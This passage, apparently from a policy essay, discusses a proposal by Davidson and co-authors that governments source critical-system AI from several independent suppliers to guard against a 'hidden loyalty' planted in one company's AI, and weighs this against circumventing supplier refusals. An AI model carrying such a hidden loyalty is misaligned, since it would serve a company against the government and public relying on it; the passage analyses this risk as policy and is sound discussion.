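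Davidson and his co-authors also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no one could control all those systems through a hidden loyalty in one company's AI. Having several suppliers would make a government less dependent on any one company, but it would also make it easier for the government to get around a company's refusal. If Congress set the limits by law, the public would not have to rely on suppliers to refuse, and the Pentagon would have less reason to fear a refusal.
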